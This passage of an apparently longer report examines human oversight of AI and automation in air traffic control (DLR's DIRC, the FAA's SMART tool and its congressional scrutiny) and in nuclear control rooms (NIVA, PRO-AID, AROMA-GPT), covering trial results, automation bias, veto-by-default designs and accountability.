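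All seven controllers expected DIRC to hand an aircraft back automatically in an emergency, or when it could not resolve a conflict. That seems right, but it means the controller gets the hardest cases with the least time to think. Some controllers noticed a handback only when they looked closely at the display, so for a while they could believe DIRC was still in charge of an aircraft it had already handed back.

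Another DLR test suggests that dealing with DIRC can itself make the human lose track of the traffic. Böhm and colleagues had four controllers and six other air traffic experts solve a problem with a mock-up of the digital controller, then look back at a picture of the traffic, which had changed in the meantime. They missed 33% or 37% of the changes, depending on the interface. Solving the problem and spotting the change took about 19 seconds on average. The pictures were static and abstract, so the figures would not carry over to a real radar screen, but a controller who misses a change there has lost perception, the first of Endsley's levels.

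The experts in Diedrich's workshop wanted DIRC to return both aircraft in a conflict together, so that nobody has to solve only part of the conflict. Half of them liked a countdown before the handback, as long as everyone knew what zero meant. Zero could mark the handback, the loss of minimum distance or a collision, and a controller who guessed wrong would misjudge the time left.

Controllers also seem to prefer handling whole aircraft to sharing control of one with the automation. de Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024), in *Flight-Based Control Allocation*, argue against splitting functions and tasks between human and automation because each then has to wait for the other. Diedrich tried such a split for a partial failure in which DIRC could still steer an aircraft but not manage its altitude. Some experts found it confusing, and Diedrich concluded that sharing one aircraft has no advantage.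 Böhm and colleagues discussed a simpler boundary, with DIRC guiding everything above about 36,500 feet. Participants liked its clarity but thought it would get in the way during an emergency. No boundary settles who is accountable for a conflict between one of DIRC's aircraft and one of the human's. Hunger and Theis leave that question open, although they expect the human to remain responsible for safe traffic.

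### What the simulations measured

*Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency* (2025) reports DLR's most detailed published trial, which came before DIRC. In autumn 2023, seven controllers from Germany and Austria each ran a simulated sector both alone with six support tools and as part of a normal pair. One tool highlighted conflicts, and another proposed conflict-free routes. Traffic was at 40% or 80% of declared capacity. People playing pilots and neighbouring controllers added complications such as a sick passenger or a misheard instruction.

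The pairs let aircraft come too close seven times, six of them in heavy traffic, while the controllers working alone never did. In heavy traffic, aircraft left the sector at the wrong height about equally often, 10 times a run with pairs and 9.3 with one controller. In light traffic, this happened slightly more often with one controller, 5.8 times a run against 4.3, perhaps because there was no planner to catch the mistake. None of these differences was statistically significant.

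The trial also changed more than the number of people. The lone controllers could send instructions to every aircraft by data link. The simulated pilots answered these as fast as they would by voice, but real pilots can take up to two minutes. In heavy traffic, the pairs' executive controllers spent 22% of the time talking on the radio, compared with 2% for the lone controllers. The tools and the data link may therefore explain the good result, and pairs might have done as well or better with both. The controllers rated their workload higher when they worked alone. Böhm and colleagues attribute extra workload to the number of new tools, and give this as the reason for developing a digital controller that acts by itself. Engel and colleagues credit the 80% result to DIRC, but the trial had no digital controller.

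In June 2026, DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* reported that human controllers working with DIRC managed up to 25% more traffic than a sector's current maximum. DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* describes the same level as safe and efficient, and presents DIRC as a way to run a sector with one controller. Neither announcement gives the number of participants, explains how safety was measured, or reports any test in which DIRC failed. The jump from 80% to 125% is large, and the report on the 2023 trial had warned against extrapolating its findings even to 100%. Until DLR publishes the details, the figure shows that some teams handled the traffic in a simulator, but not how much margin they had left.

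Even a full report could not show how often rare failures would happen. The 14 runs with a lone controller in 2023 add up to about 11 hours of analysed traffic. If nothing goes wrong in 11 hours, the true rate could still be up to 0.27 events an hour, or about one every four hours, by the usual statistical rule (three divided by the hours observed). Real air traffic control has to be safer than that by many orders of magnitude. Researchers can and should trigger failures on purpose, but they can only trigger the ones they have thought of.

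In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) put AI agents through the simulator assessments that British trainee controllers have to pass, with expert instructors helping to judge the results. This is a more realistic test than the simplified traffic used in many academic studies. But a human trainee who passes goes on to work with live traffic under supervision, and an AI agent would need some equivalent.

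Skill loss is harder still to simulate. The controllers in the 2023 trial had worked for almost nine years on average, all of it without DIRC. An experiment lasting a few days can show how such people take an aircraft back, but it can't test someone who has spent ten years with DIRC handling the easy flights, or who has never worked a full sector without it. Hunger and Theis favour teamwork over mere supervision because it keeps the human's skills in use. That is plausible as long as the human handles enough traffic to stay in practice, but nobody yet knows how much traffic that requires.

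### Acting unless the controller objects

HAIKU, the EU project behind the FOCUS cockpit assistant, has also designed an assistant for remote towers, where controllers watch an airport on screens from another location. The assistant takes over repetitive tasks while the controller watches for anything abnormal, such as a pilot breaking off a landing or an aircraft that fails to leave the runway. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes the controller as in charge, but the assistant can take certain actions unless the controller vetoes them.

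An assistant that recommends an action waits for the controller's approval, whereas one that acts unless vetoed goes ahead even if the controller is on the phone and hasn't noticed. Suppose, for illustration, that the assistant proposes 400 actions a day, that 1% of them are wrong, and that the controller overlooks one in 20. If the assistant acts unless vetoed, a wrong action goes through unseen every five days on average (400 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.2 a day). If it only recommends, the same lapses delay 20 actions a day but let no wrong one through, although the controller might still carelessly approve a bad one.

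The safer default therefore depends on the action. Forgetting to pass a departing aircraft to the next frequency is a common slip, and an assistant that makes the handover automatically may well prevent more trouble than it causes. A landing clearance is different, because a wrong one can put two aircraft on the same runway.

The default also changes what a post-event review can find out. When a controller accepts a recommendation, the log contains a timestamped human action, but when a controller doesn't veto, it contains nothing, whether the controller read the message and agreed, saw it too late, or never saw it. An investigator would have to infer which of these happened from other evidence, such as any eye-tracking data, how long the message was on the screen, what the controller was saying at the time, and how quickly the same person had vetoed earlier actions. The distinction also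 matters for just culture. A reviewer can compare a decision to agree with a bad action with the controller's training, while missing a message in a busy minute may have more to do with the design.

DIRC leaves even less evidence, because it gives controllers no chance to object before each action. The last human decision on record may be the delegation, made several minutes earlier. A designer could require a click to confirm important actions, but some of the controllers who tested DIRC's interface thought even two clicks for a delegation were too many. They have good reason to want fewer clicks, but removing a click also removes a record of human agreement.

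### Is added capacity a safety gain?

The case for DIRC, as stated in the title of the report on the 2023 trial, is that safety and lower cost go together. Staff shortages leave some controllers alone or overstretched, and DIRC, which doesn't tire, could catch conflicts they miss. If a sector kept its current staff and traffic, DIRC's extra capacity would be a reserve for difficult moments, which would improve safety.

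However, the business case depends on using the reserve. Engel and colleagues assume that DIRC cuts the need for en-route controllers by 35%, which would save European air traffic services up to €560 million a year. They also suggest keeping some of the freed staff as a reserve or giving each controller less airspace, which would reduce delays and protect part of the margin. But services would still have to pay the controllers they kept in reserve, which would reduce the savings.

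The 2023 trial's report cites an estimate that a second controller adds 60% to the number of flights one controller can handle. By that estimate, if a pair can handle 60 flights an hour, one controller alone can handle 37.5, which gives a rough idea of the capacity at stake when DIRC fails.

| Staff and traffic | Flights an hour | Limit without DIRC | Load if DIRC fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two controllers, current maximum | 60 | 60 | 100% |
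| Two controllers, 25% more traffic | 75 | 60 | 125% |
| One controller, current maximum | 60 | 37.5 | 160% |
| One controller, 25% more traffic | 75 | 37.5 | 200% |

If each flight takes 12 minutes to cross the sector, then at 75 flights an hour 15 aircraft are inside at any moment, twice as many as one person can handle. Controllers in neighbouring sectors can hold back new arrivals, as they already do when a control centre loses its radios. Even if they did so immediately, it would take six minutes for the number to fall to 7.5. Two airliners flying towards each other at 900 km/h get 180 kilometres closer in that time. If the neighbouring sectors used the same software and it failed everywhere at once, their controllers would be overloaded too.

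The calculation makes the human's task look easier than it would be, because it assumes a practised controller who already knows where every aircraft is going. In reality, the controller would have to build up a picture of the aircraft that DIRC had been handling. Diedrich's experts suggested that, in a partial failure affecting many aircraft, the controller could accept them all with a single click so as not to overlook one. That would quickly settle who is responsible for the aircraft, but the controller would still have to work out what each one needs. Three of the experts also doubted that they could trust the rest of the system once part of it had failed.

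The best answer so far comes from EUROCONTROL's control centre in Maastricht, which is developing a digital controller called ARGOS. Its fully automatic mode is meant for sectors with little traffic. According to Diedrich, ARGOS chooses solutions that should keep traffic safe for a certain period if something unexpected happens, such as an aircraft losing its data link, while the controller gets back into the loop. If that period is reliably longer than the controller needs, a sector could safely carry somewhat more traffic than its staff could handle unaided.

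Researchers could test this by switching DIRC off without warning at 125% of capacity, with one controller on duty, and measuring how long the controller takes to regain control and how close the aircraft come to each other. They would need to repeat the test as controllers spend more years working with DIRC, because a traffic limit that was safe for the first generation of controllers may be too high for the next.

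## The FAA's AI adviser for air traffic managers

The United States already uses an AI assistant in live air traffic work, although for a smaller job than DIRC's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control, began using SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) around Washington on 21 September 2026. On 10 November it extended the system to all 22 of its en route centres, the regional facilities that control high-altitude traffic. SMART predicts where the sky will get crowded and recommends other routes or departure times, but it does not send instructions to aircraft.

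Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company that already sells similar software to airlines, supplies SMART under a 12-year contract worth nearly $876 million. The Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) presents SMART as an addition to a larger product, covered by the same contract, that will replace the ageing software FAA traffic managers use to balance traffic against capacity. The larger product is still in development. According to MeriTalk, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that SMART was a part the agency could try out with airlines in the meantime.

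### Managing flow and keeping aircraft apart

A controller keeps the aircraft in one sector safely apart and plans minutes ahead, while a traffic manager plans hours or days ahead to try to keep any sector or airport from getting more aircraft than it can take. The national traffic managers work at a command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The FAA's *Air Traffic Control System Command Center (ATCSCC)* lists their tools, which include reroutes, fixed gaps between aircraft in a stream, delays on the ground and, at the extreme, a ground stop that halts departures.

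A mistake in flow management usually wastes time and fuel, and people have hours to notice it, whereas a mistake in separation can bring two aircraft together almost at once. A flow mistake becomes dangerous when it overloads a controller. Suppose a storm forecast is wrong and traffic managers reroute 40 flights through a sector that is one controller short. The controller handling those flights is then more likely to give an unsafe instruction. If an accident followed, an investigator could name the reroute as a contributing factor, even though the traffic managers never spoke to a pilot.

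This is why it matters little that SMART is meant to cut delays and not to improve safety, as FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* puts it. The FAA is also not quite consistent about this. Its fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, says that controllers are responsible for keeping aircraft separated and that SMART helps them do it.

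### Following one recommendation

If SMART predicts storms near Reagan National Airport at 5 p.m., it might recommend that a flight from Atlanta leave 15 minutes early and take a route further west. AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* describes the stages such a recommendation goes through.

The software first combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. It might suggest the western route because of the storm forecast, a staff shortage in a sector on the usual route, or both. To find out, someone would need a record of the inputs and how much each one counted. It is not publicly known whether SMART keeps such a record, and in October members of Congress were still asking which AI models it uses.

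FAA specialists at a single site near Washington then analyse the output and send recommendations to the command centre. They work directly with the platform, so they can see the reasons for a recommendation better than anyone else, even if they cannot follow the model's calculations.

The command centre staff can see traffic across the whole country, so they might know, for example, that another reroute has already filled the western route. But public descriptions of the process mention only recommendations being passed on, not explanations. If staff don't receive explanations, they can judge whether the plan is workable but not whether the forecast behind it is sound.

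Next, managers at the local facility accept or decline the recommendation. They know things that a national database may not, such as that two controllers went home ill an hour ago. SMART uses staffing data, which may already include these absences or may date from the morning. If managers can't see how current the data is, they have to guess whether the recommendation accounts for the absences.

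The controller on duty knows the least about why a flight was rerouted. Bedford testified that SMART runs separately from the systems in towers and en route centres, so the controller presumably sees only an Atlanta flight on an unusual route. The separation is good engineering, because a fault in SMART cannot corrupt the radar display, but it also means that the controller handling the flight may not know that an AI proposed the change.

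A second path goes through the airlines, and Bedford emphasized it most in December. He described SMART as helping airlines find better routes for the flight plans they submit. An airline that takes the advice files the western route as its own. The record of where the route came from could then go back only as far as the airline. An investigator who pulled the flight plan would find the airline's name but no mention of SMART.

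Three groups of FAA staff review a recommendation on the first path, but three reviews can catch few more bad recommendations than one if only one group can see the reasons behind them. Some invented figures show the effect. If each group independently catches half of the bad recommendations that reach it, one in eight gets through. If only the specialists can see the reasons, and the other two groups catch just one in ten because they check only whether the plan is workable, about 40% get through (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9). The specialists alone would let through 50%.

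Before SMART, controllers already had to take human planners' reroutes on trust, and the old arrangement had a serious weakness that SMART addresses. According to the fact sheet, the FAA and the airlines often plan with different data on different timetables, so they may not discover a conflict until the aircraft is at the gate or in the air. A common view of weather, schedules and capacity would give them more shared situation awareness. But two planners with different forecasts may notice that they disagree and ask why. If both use SMART and its forecast is wrong, they will have no disagreement to prompt that question.

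### What the first results measure

When the FAA announced the nationwide expansion, it said SMART had helped reroute 180 flights since the September launch, saving an average of 10 minutes and just under 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is between three and four flights a day over the 50 days, and about 30 hours and 14,000 gallons saved in total. FedScoop's *FAA blames telecommunications issue for nationwide ground stop* reports that the agency called this a successful initial rollout.

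The figures are plausible, but they leave out most of what a traffic manager would need to know. The average saving presumably compares each rerouted flight with the same flight on its original route, so it depends on how the FAA estimated the delay the flight would have had there. The average also covers only the flights that changed route. If moving one flight saves it 10 minutes but delays 12 others by a minute each, total delay rises by two minutes.

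The number of recommendations is missing too. If SMART made 200 and staff accepted 180, either the advice was very good or the reviewers were approving almost anything, which would suggest automation bias. If it made 2,000, the reviewers were selective, and the savings may be due as much to their judgement as to the software. To tell these cases apart, the FAA would need to examine the rejected recommendations and the accepted ones that turned out badly. The figures also don't cover safety, such as how often a reroute pushed a sector close to its limit or how it affected controllers' workload.

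A storm moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, and 19 flights bound for Reagan National had to divert. Bedford told the subcommittee that SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find routes around it. The FAA could check that claim by running the same version of SMART on the data it would have had that afternoon to see whether it warned in time. It should also run SMART on data from ordinary afternoons to check for false alarms. A system that predicted a fast storm every day would catch the real one, but traffic managers would soon ignore its warnings.

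### Who answers for a bad recommendation

The FAA and its contractor both say that humans remain in control. "The machine never makes a decision", Phillip Buckendorf, the head of Air Space Intelligence, said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*. He added that the tool is for traffic managers and that controllers still keep aircraft apart. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has promised that a human will always manage American airspace. CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* reports that he has called SMART essentially "dumb AI".

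This seems right as a description of who can stop a recommendation. On EASA's scale, SMART would probably be at Level 1B, where the operator keeps full authority. But April McClain Delaney, a House Democrat from Maryland, wants the FAA to explain who is accountable when something goes wrong, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*. If several people have approved a recommendation, "a human decided" does not identify which one. The specialist can say that the command centre had the wider picture, the command centre can say that local managers were free to decline, and the managers can say that the controller was responsible for separation. The controller has nobody further down the chain to hold responsible, so this job is the most likely moral crumple zone.

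In a letter of 9 October, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), more than two dozen House Democrats asked the FAA to pause SMART. They also asked how much weight staff should give its recommendations, whether controllers and traffic specialists can override one after local managers have accepted it, and whether anyone logs what was accepted or overridden. A post-event review could establish who had a real choice if there were a log and staff had a clear right to refuse; otherwise, the reviewer would have to rely on what people remember.

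A memorandum from the White House budget office classes AI in traffic control systems as "high-impact", which requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment with independent review, and operator training. In the same letter, the lawmakers asked whether the Department of Transportation had applied this label to SMART and, if not, requested its written reasons. The FAA could argue that a planning tool is not a traffic control system, but that argument weakens the more controllers' workload depends on the plans.

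The critics have the better evidence on training and consultation. Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'* reports that Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, said on launch day he had learned that controllers had neither helped to design the system nor received training on it. A conversation with Bedford later eased some of his worries, according to *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026), but he still signed the October letter. The National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), the controllers' union, said in WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* that it had played no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART and so could not judge its effect on controllers. NATCA's statement does not prove that nobody tested the system. The FAA might also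 reply that controllers need no training on software they do not use, but they handle the traffic that results when local managers decide on its recommendations.

Airlines have been more supportive, and their trade association praised SMART's potential to improve safety, capacity and efficiency. Dave Riley, a retired controller, told WWNO that he did not fear the software but doubted it would solve the larger problem of the FAA being thousands of controllers short.

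Four days after the October letter, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the project. MeriTalk reports that they want the GAO to check the FAA's risk assessments and training, and whether the FAA has set measurable standards for safety and reliability. 24 House Democrats wrote to Bedford again on 24 November. The FAA had expanded SMART nationwide 50 days into a planned 90-day evaluation, and they asked what data justified this and what would keep traffic moving if SMART failed. They also cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns. The FAA told CNA it would reply to the lawmakers directly.

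Bedford answered some of this in testimony a week later. He said that airlines and others had asked to try SMART on routes outside the Washington region, and that the FAA had placed a safety officer in the project. Hank Johnson of Georgia asked which benchmarks had shown that SMART was ready to expand, and Bedford named none. Johnson worried that in the rush to modernise "we are beginning to confuse speed with progress", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026).

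Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the full committee, argued that if SMART left controllers' work unchanged, the aviation unions would say so, and that he was hearing the opposite. But in its public statement in September, the union NATCA said only that it could not tell. All the signatories are Democrats questioning a Republican administration that wants another $50 billion from Congress for air traffic modernisation, so both sides have reasons to exaggerate. The missing benchmarks would be a problem under any administration, because nobody can now say what result would have kept SMART in Washington.

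### The ground stop of 13 November

Three days after the expansion, the FAA halted departures at every US airport. At about 3.30 pm Eastern Time, the network that carries its radar and radio links had become unstable, and the problem spread to 17 of the 22 en route centres. All of the about 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely. The FAA lifted the order at about 8.15 pm, according to Business Standard's *US aviation shutdown explained*.

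Many people wondered about SMART because of the timing. Campbell reports in *FAA issues rare full ground stop, airplanes stuck on tarmacs nationwide* that when a reporter asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin about it that day, he answered, "We're looking at that". Air Space Intelligence denied any connection while the ground stop was still in force. At 9.58 pm, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* that the agency had ruled out the system as the cause. But Rose, Kim and Chappell (2026) recount in *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* that Duffy, pressed by reporters that evening, could not explain why the network had overloaded on an ordinary day.

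The FAA therefore ruled out SMART before it could say what had happened. That can be reasonable, because an investigator does not need to know the cause to rule out something that had no connection to the failure. The FAA argued roughly this. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) summarises its argument as being that SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. This argument is incomplete by itself, because SMART collects data from many sources, and software that fetches data sends requests that can add to the load on a network. There is no sign that this happened, but the FAA's argument does not rule it out.

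The later findings are much stronger. On 15 November the FAA reported that its network had been receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and named a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, as possible sources. Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports that Bedford, in his testimony, traced the failure to El Dorado. A technician from the contractor L3Harris had tried and failed to install a router there on 21 October. He returned on 13 November and forced the change through, unaware of a fault in the fibre-optic line. Signals then flooded a backup copper line and the rest of the network.

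L3Harris instead blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent upgrade from copper to fibre made worse. The two accounts differ on what was faulty, and so perhaps on who should pay, but in both the cause is in the network equipment. SMART very probably had nothing to do with the ground stop. L3Harris would have had good reason to blame another company's software if its engineers had found a link, and the failed first attempt came almost three weeks before SMART went nationwide.

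Still, every organisation behind that conclusion has a stake in it. An outsider could confirm it with four records:

- network logs with the time and source of each connection attempt, starting before the trouble began
- a map of every link between SMART and the FAA's network on that day, including links that only fetch data
- a list of all changes to either system in the preceding weeks
- a test that repeats the router change on a copy of the network with SMART disconnected

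The test would be the most convincing, because if the flood starts again without SMART, SMART was not needed to cause it. The list of changes may be the hardest to get. GAO's *AIR TRAFFIC CONTROL SYSTEMS* (2026) found in September that the FAA was running the first phase of its modernisation from 11,389 separate project schedules, with no master schedule linking them.

The ground stop was also an unplanned test of SMART. Radar feeds were cutting in and out, and some aircraft positions in SMART's data may have been missing or old. In October the lawmakers had asked how SMART performs with degraded data or during an outage. Its log for that afternoon would show whether it flagged the bad data, stopped making recommendations, or kept recommending routes for aircraft that were no longer where its data placed them.

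Software may not detect such a problem by itself. Nick Daniels, NATCA's president, said in KCLU's *Air traffic controllers' union head on the nationwide ground stop* (2026) that controllers are the first to notice when equipment goes wrong, and that reporting it is their job. They can report a radio that cuts out, but to report a problem with SMART they would have to know which of their flights it had moved, and why.

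## AI assistants in nuclear power plants

Nuclear operators cannot look inside a reactor, so they depend on their instruments even more than air traffic controllers do. In 1979, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. The control room had no reliable indication of the valve's position or of how much water remained. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) counts both gaps as major design failures. The operators concluded that the system held too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

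American plants then changed both their control rooms and their crews, and an AI assistant has to fit in with both. Plants already use AI to find documents, but AI that diagnoses faults is still mostly in laboratories and on test rigs.

### How a control room crew works

An American crew usually has two or more reactor operators at the panels, a supervisor who directs them and a shift manager above the supervisor. Operators typically spend up to 18 months in classrooms and simulators before they get a licence, according to Texas A&M Engineering (2026).

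When alarms go off, the crew works out what is happening and decides which written procedure applies. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) points out that large reactors have so many procedures for abnormal events that choosing the right one under time pressure is hard. A late or wrong choice can turn an abnormal event into an emergency.

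When the crew is following a procedure, the supervisor reads out a step and gives the order. The operator repeats it back and acts only after the supervisor confirms the repetition. This catches a misheard valve number before anyone touches the valve, but not an order that was wrong from the start, because the operator will repeat that order accurately too.

Partly for that reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) added a shift technical adviser after Three Mile Island. The adviser, who has engineering training, is meant to stand back from the panels and check whether the crew's explanation fits what the plant is doing.

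Advisers find it hard to stay independent of the crew. *Experiments performed in Halden simulators, the link between technology and crew roles* (Bye, 2020) summarises work at the Halden Project, an international research programme based in Norway. In one study with Swedish operators, an adviser helped in some circumstances but did not improve the crew's performance overall. A plausible reason is that supervisors gave the advisers tasks, and the advisers became ordinary members of the team. They seemed to have a better overview when they sat in another room and watched the crew on video.

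Another Halden study rated how well crews thought together, such as by consulting and backing each other up. In complex accidents, the better-rated crews reached a diagnosis sooner (a correlation of −0.60 between rating and time). In textbook accidents, there was almost no correlation (0.01). A trial that used only textbook accidents could therefore miss an AI assistant's effect on the crew's teamwork.

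### Which place an AI could fill

Software can already do part of the work at the panels. In July, Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) described an AI model that remotely adjusted the power of a small reactor at Purdue University. The reactor's own safety systems kept full control throughout. This limits the harm a bad command can do, but a low-power research reactor also tolerates errors far better than a power station does.

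AI could also check procedure steps. Some modern control rooms have computerised procedures that mark each step with a green tick if the plant meets the condition and a red cross if it doesn't. Halden researchers deliberately made this function fail. Operators without licences noticed the false crosses, because these held up the work, but missed the false ticks, which let them carry on. Missing the false ticks is a form of automation bias. In a follow-up at a power plant's training simulator, the crew checked everything and did not make the same mistake. Their plant's rules required this checking and the plant had trained them to do it, so the working rules may matter as much as the software.

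The role of technical adviser looks like the best fit for an AI assistant, since the adviser advises the crew but doesn't operate the controls. But most of today's assistants answer questions, and a crew that has misunderstood the accident will ask the wrong ones. A good human adviser raises issues nobody has asked about. To do the same, an AI would need its own feed of plant data and permission to interrupt, and every needless interruption would add to the alarms that crews already struggle with.

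The supervisor's role is the least suitable one for an AI assistant. *Human Factors Review of AI-Based Autonomous Operation in Nuclear Power Plants* (Han and Kim, 2026) describes the NRC's provisional scale of AI autonomy. At Level 1, the AI offers guidance that cannot affect plant safety or control. At Level 2, it makes recommendations that could affect them, and a person vets these and carries them out. At Level 3, it decides and acts under human oversight, and at Level 4 it does so without oversight. No level describes an AI that gives people orders to carry out, as a supervisor does.

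A tool's level on the NRC's scale also depends on what its output could affect, unlike on EASA's scale for aviation. The same search tool can therefore move from Level 1 to Level 2 when someone uses it on a live fault.

### NIVA and the search for documents

On 18 August 2026 the start-up Atomic Canyon released the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) to the US nuclear fleet. According to *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, sponsors the project, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) manages it.

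World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes two assistants. One answers plain-language questions from regulations, standards and technical reports. The other searches records of past events by meaning, so an engineer who asks about a pump that failed after an "oil change" should also find a report that mentions "replacing lubricant". The search uses models that Atomic Canyon trained on more than 53 million pages of NRC documents. According to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool*, NIVA combines these models with the industry's private records.

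Plants tried the assistants for six months before the release. The early users included Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors. The launch announcements give no figures for how often the answers were right or how much time they saved. Nuclear Engineering International reports that earlier work at the Diablo Canyon plant in California proved the AI could handle nuclear jargon without dangerous errors, but it gives no test result either. Austin's slides from March include a warning that all the screenshots show unverified output.

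NIVA's main safeguard is that each answer cites the records behind it. Engineers can catch invented facts by opening the cited records. Citations help less when a record is real but concerns a different model of pump, and they don't show whether the search missed a more relevant report. To check for that, an engineer has to search again independently, which is the work NIVA was supposed to save.

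The planned troubleshooting module will suggest what may have failed and take staff through the problem step by step, with a citation for each suggestion. Austin's schedule had the module in the second quarter of 2026, but by August Atomic Canyon was aiming for a pilot later in the year.

*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) distinguishes uses of AI outside the control loop, where engineers have time to check an answer, from uses inside it, where people and systems affect the plant in real time. A tool for searching past events raises few concerns outside the loop. But if it gives operators live advice, Bye thinks it should meet the same requirements as any other advisory system in the control room.

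The tool could cross that line without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a pump starts to vibrate at 3 a.m. and the control room phones the engineer on call. The engineer asks NIVA, reads the first suggestion and passes it on. The crew now has AI advice on a live fault, but they hear it from a colleague and without citations. A plant could prevent this by requiring anyone who relays an assistant's answer to say where it came from.

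### One faulty thermometer and PRO-AID

PRO-AID, from Argonne National Laboratory, works on live data from the start. In *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024) connected it to a language model and tested the combination on a rig that circulates liquid sodium, a coolant for some advanced reactors.

Part of the rig purifies the sodium by cooling it until impurities settle out. The hot sodium first passes through a heat exchanger, where it warms the cold sodium coming back. Thermocouples, which are electrical thermometers, measure the temperature where each stream enters and leaves. The staff added a false 10 °C to the reading from TC 117, the thermocouple at the hot side's outlet.

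PRO-AID, the physics tool, finds the fault by checking equations that must hold when everything works. The same sodium flows through both sides, so if no heat leaks away, the hot side should cool by as much as the cold side warms. Suppose, using invented temperatures, that the hot side cools from 300 to 200 °C and the cold side warms from 150 to 250 °C. Both changes are 100 °C, so the difference between them, called the residual, is zero. If TC 117 wrongly shows 210 °C, the hot side seems to cool by only 90 °C, and the residual is −10 °C.

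One residual shows only that something is wrong. To find out what, PRO-AID repeats a related equation several times, each time replacing a different thermocouple's reading with a value calculated from the other instruments. The table assumes a single fault, and the entry for R4 is inferred from the pattern of the others.

| Equation | Thermocouples used | Residual after the fault | What follows |
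|---|---|---|---|
| R1 and R2 | TC 114, 116, 117 and 119 | Not zero | Something is wrong |
| R3 | All but TC 114 | Not zero | TC 114 is not the cause |
| R5 | All but TC 119 | Not zero | TC 119 is not the cause |
| R6 | All but TC 116 | Not zero | TC 116 is not the cause |
| R4 | All but TC 117 | Zero | The other readings agree, so TC 117 is at fault |

The residuals took about a minute to change after the staff introduced the error, because PRO-AID waits until a change is too large to be noise. That delay is acceptable for a drifting thermometer but might be too long for a faster fault.

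**A symbolic layer limits the language model.** The layer is ordinary software that stores which equations depend on which sensors and which faults would disturb them. It selects the facts sent to the language model, GPT-4, which could take in only about 12 pages of text at a time. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* quotes Argonne as saying that the layer "acts to eliminate hallucinations".

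The language model correctly identified TC 117 as the faulty sensor and listed the five equations that had failed, but its other answers were weaker. When asked why it had ruled out the other faults, it listed F1 to F4 and F7 to F9. The fault in TC 117 was F6, so the list should also have covered F5. An operator could not tell whether F5 had been ruled out, left out by mistake or never defined. When asked about TC 119, which was working, the model correctly classified the sensor as normal, but the reasons it gave, that the readings were rising and becoming less consistent, suggested a fault.

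These slips would matter in a control room, because operators are supposed to use the explanation to judge the diagnosis. The symbolic layer controls what the model receives, and the physics constrains the diagnosis, but nothing checked what the model wrote. Software could at least compare the faults and sensors named in an answer with PRO-AID's own list before operators see the answer.

The demonstration also covered only one fault on one rig, and no operators used the system to make a decision. PRO-AID can recognise only faults that somebody has modelled. Two simultaneous faults might produce a pattern that matches neither, but Dave and colleagues did not test that case.

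### AROMA-GPT and the digital twin

Researchers at Texas A&M University want to give the language model a larger role. Texas A&M Engineering's *Accelerating nuclear engineering research with AI* (2026) describes AROMA-GPT as an agent for supervising and controlling advanced reactors. It would be at Level 3 on the NRC's scale if it acted on its own decisions.

The group's earlier paper, *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), shows how such an agent could monitor a plant. The researchers connected GPT-4o to a rig of pipes and heaters and to the rig's digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the real equipment. When an operator types a question, the software adds measurements and the twin's predictions to it, and GPT-4o answers.

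If the rig is 10 °C hotter than the twin predicts, a sensor may be wrong, the equipment may be faulty, or the twin may not match the rig. PRO-AID's equations can distinguish between some of these explanations before the language model is involved. In the Texas A&M workflow, GPT-4o interprets the data itself, so it can respond to situations nobody has modelled, but its conclusions are less well supported.

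*Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025) describes a language model that passes some questions to separate diagnostic tools and answers others from a structured description of the plant. The model performed well on 60 test queries, which measured things like whether it called the right tool, but not how an operator would use its answers.

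### No published trial with a whole crew

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given AI advice to a complete licensed crew and measured the effect. The closest nuclear work stops short in different ways:

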